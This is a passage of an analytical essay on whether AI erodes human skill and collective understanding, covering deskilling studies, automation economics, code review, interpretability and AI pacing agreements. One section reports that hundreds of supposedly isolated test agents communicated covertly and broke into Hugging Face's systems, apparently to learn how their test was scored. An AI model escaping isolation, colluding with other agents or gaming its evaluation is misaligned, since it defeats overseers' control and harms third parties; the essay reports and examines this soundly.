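Other studies suggest something similar. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles, let some of them ask for AI help with further puzzles, and then tested everyone again without AI. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final test. Because they chose whether to ask, part of the difference may come from existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

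*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the paper links to AI was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. This may be because people can't use AI to qualify for these competitions, so those who had let it replace their practice didn't get in. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that a society could still find capable people by testing them without AI. A central bank could choose its examiners this way.

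### Skills that people already have

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked how well doctors who regularly used such software did without it.

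The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, since every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

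The examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so something else may have changed, such as the kind of patient examined without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might explain the result.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used AI software. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

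| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear difference between how these doctors performed before they had the software and after they stopped using it.

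The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian margin of error still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose some skill while they use the software and recover it after they stop. If they are right, the loss is less worrying for a hospital that can work without AI for a few months, but it would still affect a doctor whose software suddenly failed.

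Spotting a polyp is also a fairly narrow skill, closer to noticing that something is wrong than to finding out why. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about whether doctors are losing their understanding of disease, and even less about whether economists are losing their understanding of the credit market.

### Accepting wrong answers

People can keep their abilities and still not use them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

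In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. They did not know that the chatbot gave the right answer to some questions and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people who worked alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

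The figure of 80% sounds alarming but is hard to interpret. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people often think of by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. From these figures, one can also work out how reliable the chatbot had to be to help people on average:

31.5 + 39.5·p = 45.8, so p ≈ 0.36

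The adviser was worth having if it was right more than about 36% of the time, so relying on it was a reasonable policy overall, much as rubber-stamping is for Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss. But people who follow an adviser whether it is right or wrong can't act as a check on it.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each question how they had done. This improved their results, but wrong advice still made them less accurate. The effect also occurs with automation other than chatbots. In a Volvo experiment described by The Straits Times, almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road.

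Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. An organisation could choose its overseers with this in mind. The experiments tested people on short puzzles on one occasion, so they don't show whether months of consulting AI make people worse at thinking. The participants also had no colleagues to argue with, unlike an examiner at a central bank.

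### AI as a teacher

AI can also help people learn. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested this in a Harvard physics course in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Each of 194 students studied one topic in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor that guided them through the material. With the tutor, students typically learned more than twice as much, and in less time. The World Bank's *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports that a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, in which pupils used a chatbot under teachers' guidance, raised their test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours and the teachers.

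A trial in Turkey helps explain why AI sometimes teaches people and sometimes leaves them worse off. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high school students practise mathematics. Some had an ordinary chatbot, some had one that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some had neither.

| Compared with students who had no AI | While practising | In a later exam without AI |
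|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

The hints prevented the harm but didn't produce a lasting gain. This result and the coding experiment suggest that the outcome depends on whether people still have to do the thinking. A loan officer who asks an AI system why the capital rule matters might understand the credit market better than her predecessor did, but she probably won't if she asks only whether to approve a loan. Teachers can give their students the version with hints, but a bank that wants quick decisions has less reason to give it to its staff.

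### How fast AI is spreading

If AI spreads slowly, people will have more time to find out which skills they are losing and respond. In July 2026, 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to Census figures reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would be using it by early 2031.

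Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and changing how organisations work to benefit from them. With electricity, this last step took decades because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them before electric motors paid off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

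The figure of 22% is consistent with their view, but it is weak evidence of how much people still understand. It includes both a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements and a bank that uses AI to allocate credit. If all ten lenders in the imaginary country adopted AI, the national figure would hardly change, but every loan to a firm would involve AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, Bainbridge's problem becomes more important, because more people will supervise work they rarely do themselves. Slow adoption gives people time to prepare, but it could also let a skill disappear so gradually that nobody decides to protect it.

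### Six weeks to reconstruct three days

In July 2026, a very large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. People had to find out what the agents had done. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

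OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published the fuller reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' reasons were less certain, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

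So people could still reconstruct a complicated event involving far more agents than anyone could have watched. American regulators took longer, nearly five months, to explain the Flash Crash, though the two investigations had different aims. But 44 days is a long time when systems change often. If the ten lenders each made ten changes a day, they would make 4,400 changes while investigators were still working on the first.

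Like the Flash Crash, the attack was easier to investigate than a slow fall in lending would be, because much of the evidence may be gone before anyone asks why lending has fallen.

### From individuals to a society

None of the experiments measures collective understanding. Part of the difficulty, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), is that controlled studies can measure learning only in small groups, while AI companies have data on huge numbers of users but can't tell from it what those users are learning. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

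Even perfect data on individuals wouldn't show whether a society is losing its ability to understand, because a society can keep knowledge that most of its members lack. Few people today can shoe a horse or navigate by the stars, and societies manage because some still can and the rest rarely need to. A country could likewise keep its understanding of credit if most loan officers lost theirs, provided enough examiners kept it and parliament knew whom to ask.

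A society can also lose collective understanding while its members stay almost as capable as before. Suppose ten people independently review a bank's lending, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a fault.

| What changes | Chance that somebody notices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% |
| Each person's chance falls by a fifth, to 24% | 94% |
| The same fall, and only two people still look | 42% |
| The same fall, and all ten rely on one AI system and miss the same things | 24% |

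A fall of a fifth, about what the Polish study found, hardly matters here by itself. How many people still look and whether they think independently matter much more. The work on cognitive surrender may therefore be more relevant to society than the studies of fading skill, because people who all adopt one system's answers also share its mistakes, as the voters who all followed one adviser did. For the same reason, a bank that replaces eight of its ten reviewers may do more damage than one whose reviewers are all slightly out of practice.

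Bainbridge's point about successors suggests a slower kind of loss. Suppose a country has 1,000 competent examiners who learned their work before AI. Each year, 3% of the remaining members of this original group retire, and only half of their replacements ever become competent. The country would have about 870 competent examiners after ten years and about 700 after thirty. The decline would be hard to see from one year to the next, and tests of today's experts would overstate future competence. But the slow decline would also leave time to improve training if somebody was tracking the number of competent examiners.

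The evidence is fairly good that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it, and that many accept the AI's mistakes. The evidence is mixed on whether experts lose skills they already have, and very thin on whether any society understands its institutions less well than it did ten years ago. Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect for the jobs that matter most. For example, a central bank could test its examiners each year on unfamiliar cases without AI, asking what went wrong in each, and publish how many they got right.

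## What keeping the world understandable costs in competition

A central bank can test its examiners every year without worrying that a rival will undercut it, but a commercial lender has less freedom. If one of the ten lenders in the imaginary country pays people to understand its models and the other nine don't, it has to charge borrowers more, accept lower profits or hope that the understanding pays for itself. Despite this competition, lenders may accept a rule that costs them little, but they will fight or avoid an expensive one.

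Keeping the world understandable can delay improvements. If a lender may change its model only once a month, each improvement waits 15 days on average, so the delay to an improvement worth 2,000 a day costs the lender 30,000 in lost profit. Keeping staff in practice also costs money. Suppose the lender gets 50,000 applications a year and its loan officers decide one in 50 without AI. At three hours each and 60 an hour, that comes to 180,000 a year, or 3.60 per application received. The lender may also have to give up better methods because people can't follow them, and this cost is the hardest to estimate.

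A bank that lends 20,000 at a time can easily afford 3.60 per application, but a website that uses AI to judge a billion posts could not afford that for each post. Understanding therefore costs the most relative to what is at stake in each decision when AI makes huge numbers of small decisions.

### Cheap to automate, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which automation keeps getting cheaper while checking depends on scarce human experts. For each task i, they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of verifying the result:

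c_A(i) = H_i ÷ [K_C × (A + K_IP)]

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) ÷ S_nm

In the formula for automation, H_i is the task's complexity, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private knowledge such as a firm's own data. In the formula for verification, w is an expert's wage, t_fb is the time it takes to find out whether a result was good, and S_nm is the experts' accumulated experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a company was a mistake, so the investor's decision costs far more to verify.

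AI takes over a task when c_A is below w. People can afford to verify it when c_H is below B, the most that anyone will pay for verification. Catalini and colleagues use these conditions to define four quantities:

- m_A is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage.
- m_H is the share of tasks that people can afford to verify.
- Δm = m_A − m_H is the measurability gap.
- s_v, the verifiable share, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

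In a simplified version, tasks run from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty and c_A(i) = i ÷ K_C, so m_A = w × K_C until it reaches 100%. Suppose w is 2, B is 1, and feedback delays are spread evenly between zero and five years, regardless of how hard a task is to automate. Computing power (K_C) then doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, while experience (S_nm) falls from 6 to 4. People can afford to verify a task only if its results appear within B × S_nm ÷ w years, and this limit falls from 3 years to 2.

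| Share of all tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do them for less than a person (m_A) | 40% | 80% |
| People can afford to verify them (m_H) | 60% | 40% |
| Both (s_v) | 24% | 32% |
| AI can do them, but people can't afford to verify them | 16% | 48% |

People verify more AI work than before, but the amount they can't afford to verify triples. The measurability gap rises from −20 to +40 percentage points. This gap is only a rough guide, because it started out negative even though 16% of tasks were already cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the danger comes from those tasks.

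Experience falls in this example because people get less practice. In the model, experience grows with T_m, the share of time people spend doing ordinary work, and T_sim, the share they spend practising in simulations, and it fades at a rate d:

change in S_nm = T_m + T_sim − d × S_nm

People's experience settles at (T_m + T_sim) ÷ d, where T_m is the share of their time spent on ordinary work, T_sim is the share spent on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If d is 0.1, people who spend 60% of their time on ordinary work end up with experience of 6. If AI takes over a third of that work, their experience falls to 4, unless they spend the freed 20% of their time on simulated practice. Catalini and colleagues call this loss of practice the missing junior loop. Experts also speed up their own replacement when firms use their corrections as training data.

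The proofs are short and depend heavily on their assumptions. Catalini and colleagues prove that AI can do every task cheaply if computing power grows without limit, that the verifiable share can't exceed the share people can afford to verify, and that experience settles at the level above. But they assume that automation reduces practice, and they take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They don't prove that verification must stay expensive. Better tools for observing AI systems would shorten t_fb, so people could afford to verify more.

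Some evidence supports the assumption about practice. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19%. This suggests that fewer people are starting to learn these jobs, though we can't tell from it how many experts there will be in twenty years.

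Firms can also use AI to verify AI. In the model, this gets cheaper as computing power grows, so firms record more and more work as verified. But the AI checking the work may miss the same mistakes as the AI that did it. The model therefore has AI systems drift away from what people want much faster when other AI systems verify them, by an amount that Catalini and colleagues assume. The tests in which language models from different companies made the same mistakes support the idea, but they don't show how large the effect is.

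### When a firm does better without review

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will rationally leave AI work unverified when verifying it costs more than their own share of the harm. They don't derive this choice in their core model, but a simple example shows how it works.

Suppose a firm spends $1 to run a task with AI and would spend another $2 to have a person review it. Five percent of tasks cause $100 of harm, so the expected harm is $5 per task. Review prevents 60% of this harm, leaving $2. If the firm has to pay for 20% of the harm, its expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = $2.00 without review and 1 + 2 + 0.2 × 2 = $3.40 with it, so it will skip the review. The total cost to society is $6 without review and $5 with it, so the firm's choice leaves society worse off.

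If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would face the same costs as society and choose review. It would still choose review if it had to pay for only part of the harm, as long as that part was more than two-thirds. But if review cost $4, more than the $3 of harm it prevented, no liability rule that charged the firm only for the harm it caused would make review worthwhile for the firm. Punitive damages could, but society would then spend more on review than it saved.

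A firm has options between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Suppose an AI reviewer costs 10 cents and prevents 40% of the harm. Suppose also that the firm can identify the riskiest fifth of its tasks, which account for 80% of the harm, and have people review only those.

| Expected cost per task | To a firm that pays for 20% of the harm | To society |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $2.00 | $6.00 |
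| People review everything, at $2 | $3.40 | $5.00 |
| People review everything, at $4 | $5.40 | $7.00 |
| AI reviews everything | $1.70 | $4.10 |
| AI reviews everything, then people do, at $2 | $3.34 | $4.30 |
| People review the riskiest fifth, at $2 | $1.92 | $4.00 |

Human review is worthwhile even for a firm that pays for only 20% of the harm, if it chooses the tasks to review by their stakes. But this requires knowing which tasks are risky. A lender could easily pick out its largest loans, but not the small loans its model wrongly refuses to new firms.

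Once AI reviews everything, human review of everything no longer pays, even under full liability. It would cost $2 per task and prevent only $1.80 of the $3 of harm that AI review leaves. Liability could therefore reduce harm and still leave nobody who understands the work. But reviewing also has value beyond the harm it prevents in each task, because reviewers stay in practice and can explain the system to parliament when it wants to change course. If that were worth 50 cents per task to society, adding human review would be worth its cost, but no court would charge a firm for the 50 cents lost without it.

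Reviewing a random sample keeps some of this value cheaply. If people review 200 of every 10,000 tasks at $2 each, the cost averages 4 cents per task across all 10,000. If 5% of results are harmful, reviewers who catch 60% of them would find about 6 in the sample. If the harmful rate doubled, they would find about 12, which would be a reason to look more closely. A random sample can also reveal problems in tasks that nobody thought were risky.

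Liability has practical limits too. A company worth $50 million that causes $1 billion of harm can pay for at most 5% of it. People who never opened a firm because they couldn't get a loan are unlikely to sue. The EU's revised product liability law, which member states must apply from December 2026, covers software but compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refused loan. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness but doesn't think liability is enough. The blogger thezvi agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

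### Reviewing twice as much work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review as AI increased output at a software company. The company's chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

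The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI itself raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, and they are cautious even about that, because developers chose when and how much to use it. Because more people were also contributing, the total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

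| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes in total than before, but didn't keep up with the increase. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed careful reading, but the average one probably got less attention.

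He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than to add a new feature. These results may mean that AI reviewers did the job well and that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, but the measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also didn't test whether developers still understood the code. A company watching the same figures would have little reason to pay for more human review, even if its engineers were gradually losing track of how the product worked.

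This was one company, and it paid for as much AI use as its developers wanted, so other companies may see smaller changes. Studies of open-source software have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for changes written with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting contributors more equally removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors who didn't own the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

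### Whether understandable models are less accurate

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people do not necessarily have to accept worse predictions to get models they can follow. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as age, income and past defaults, she argued, simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones. They can even be more accurate, because people who understand a model can find errors in its data. But Rudin acknowledged that good interpretable models take more skill and computing time to build, and that companies can profit from keeping a model secret.

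In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to predict which of about 10,000 borrowers would repay and to explain the predictions. Rudin's team submitted a model that people could follow, and it was about as accurate as the best opaque models.

More recent research mostly supports her for data of this kind. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven models that add up a separate contribution from each factor, much like the baker's points score, with seven commonly used machine learning models. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across 20 datasets. But opaque methods are improving. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables beat earlier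 methods by a wide margin on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

Even a small gap can matter to a lender. If a bank makes 10,000 loans of 20,000 each, and an opaque model reduces defaults from the simpler model's 4% to 3.5%, the bank avoids 50 defaults and could save up to 1 million. A competitor that has to use the simpler model must make up those savings elsewhere.

Nobody has an interpretable model that performs nearly as well as the best AI systems on text, images or mathematics. A points score, for example, can't take a 40-page business plan as input. A lender could have a language model read the plan and answer specific questions, such as whether the firm has signed up any customers, and then add up points for the answers. People could check the answers against the plan and would know exactly how the points affected the decision. But the lender would lose anything useful in the plan that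 the questions didn't cover.

Requiring full transparency may also be the wrong rule. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess analysed a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. They showed that restricting lenders to fully transparent models is inefficient if the lenders' aims are fairly close to the regulator's and the best model is complex enough, and that a well-designed audit can do better. This result depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree, as does the value of the boss's right to decide in Aghion and Tirole's model.

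### Where understanding pays for itself

A company that doesn't understand its own systems can lose a lot of money. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, where old code began sending millions of unwanted orders. Its staff couldn't find the cause and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million, most of it within 45 minutes. Employing a few people who understood how the system worked would have saved the firm far more than it cost.

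Insurers can turn such rare losses into a regular premium. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, so owners had a reason to maintain them. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A firm that can show how its system works and how often it fails may find it easier to get cover. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of evidence to become a major competitive advantage, because companies that can verify their results will be able to guarantee them.

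The EU's revised product liability law gives companies another reason to keep systems understandable. If a product's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the injured person has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer that can explain its system is better able to answer the claim.

Being careful may also attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that competition also pushes companies the other way. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in this conclusion. The blogger thezvi likes the idea but worries that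 candidates may name whatever practice they think will get them the job.

In the review example, a firm that pays for 20% of the harm saves 60 cents per task in liability by having people review everything, at $2 per task. To break even, it would need another $1.40 per task from customers, insurers or fewer breakdowns. A trading firm might get this easily, because its mistakes cost it money within minutes. A lender that wrongly refuses loans to new firms loses some profit but may never discover the loss, and most of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers.

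### Getting around the rules

If understanding isn't profitable, governments can require it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Suppose a lender could save 2 million a year by skipping the required reviews. If regulators had a 10% chance of catching it each year, the fine would have to exceed 20 million to deter it. With a 50% chance, the fine would only have to exceed 4 million. Rules are therefore easier to enforce when they are cheap to follow and inspections are frequent.

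Companies can also avoid a rule without breaking it. After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks faced stricter regulation than other mortgage lenders. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), Greg Buchak and colleagues found that the other lenders' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and they attributed about 60% of this growth to the stricter regulation of banks. If parliament made only the ten lenders keep their models understandable, borrowers might move to finance companies outside the rules, and parliament would then understand the credit market as a whole less well, even though it understood the banks better.

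States also compete, and a country that slows its AI systems so that people can follow them may fear losing business or military advantage to one that doesn't. How serious this is depends on the activity. The baker will probably go on borrowing locally, so her country can regulate small loans without worrying much about what others do. It has less freedom with international finance, and the least with weapons, where an hour spent on review could lose a battle.

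Whether states can agree to slow down depends partly on what each wants. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two states. If both would rather pause but each fears the other will cheat, reliable inspection might be enough to get them to pause. It isn't enough if the leader would pause but the state behind would use the pause to catch up. In the model, the state behind then stops racing only when it becomes more worried about catastrophe.

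Inspection may also be very difficult. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear weapons. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't reliably detect, and later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. A data centre training a more powerful AI system looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would have similar trouble telling whether officials understood their government's AI systems or merely signed what the systems produced.

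### The same rule for everyone in a market

A government can reduce the competitive disadvantage by applying its rules to everyone who sells in its market, wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems or the results. If all lenders in a country must pay for review, none of them can undercut the others by skipping it. Borrowers will probably pay somewhat more, as they do for other safety rules.

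This works best for a large market that companies don't want to leave. It doesn't help exporters, who still have to compete abroad with firms that spend less on review. Governments may also weaken the rules if they think other countries are getting ahead. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI as part of a programme to reduce the regulatory burden on business.

Uniform rules can still favour large companies. If understanding a model costs 2 million a year however many loans a lender makes, that is 0.1% of the amount lent for a company that lends 2 billion and 4% for one that lends 50 million. Small lenders might close or buy the same model from a large supplier, and parliament would then have fewer independent models to compare. The central bank could avoid some of this by paying for examiners itself or by requiring less from lenders whose mistakes would do less damage.

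In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest three sensible tests for rules about the pace of AI research. The rules should cover only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid concentrating power in a few companies. A rule that made only the most careful lender explain its decisions would fail the second test.

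### Agreements to slow down

The most prominent attempt to give up some speed for understanding concerns AI research itself. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories wanted the United States to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down if it became necessary, but they didn't ask for a pause. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, thought companies had to act together because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

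The signatories disagreed about much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

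In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to AI progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

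Competition law is an obstacle to agreements between companies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat a promise to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. The ten lenders would face the same problem if they privately agreed to update their models once a month, but they would be much safer if parliament required this by law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that pacing would help companies like Anthropic keep out new competitors even if the government arranged it.

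The two governments whose cooperation matters most were hostile at first. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for companies to monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams to verify this, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the text is 308 words long and originally had no deadlines or penalties, and that the signatories were already doing most of what it calls for.

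After a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies that signed the AI accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to hold the first board committee meetings. These steps may help outsiders understand the companies better, but none of them limits how fast a company can develop AI.

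Anthropic has gone further on its own. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment with what people want. It is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing training on a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research to make later models more capable. This gives researchers time to study the new model first. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

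According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls a six-week wait "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If its rivals didn't wait, a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks and all of it by waiting 90 days. If every American company waited 90 days, none would fall behind the others, but together they would lose a quarter to half of their lead over China. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one rival showed little sign of slowing down.

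Outsiders can't easily confirm what Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original date, only Anthropic will know when training starts, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in its stock market listing document, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it published the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors thought caution would be profitable.

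Evaluators with full access could settle some of these questions. Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi reports that AI companies haven't given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect intellectual property. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, as a measure companies could publish. Outsiders could use it to follow the pace of progress, but they would still need to confirm the figures, and a company could improve its models through later training that the measure doesn't cover.

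A central bank could hold ten lenders to monthly model updates much more easily than a regulator could hold the leading AI companies to a similar schedule. The central bank could inspect the lenders' computers, compare each model with the previous month's version and withdraw the licence of any lender that cheated. No regulator yet has comparable powers over the leading AI companies in both the United States and China.
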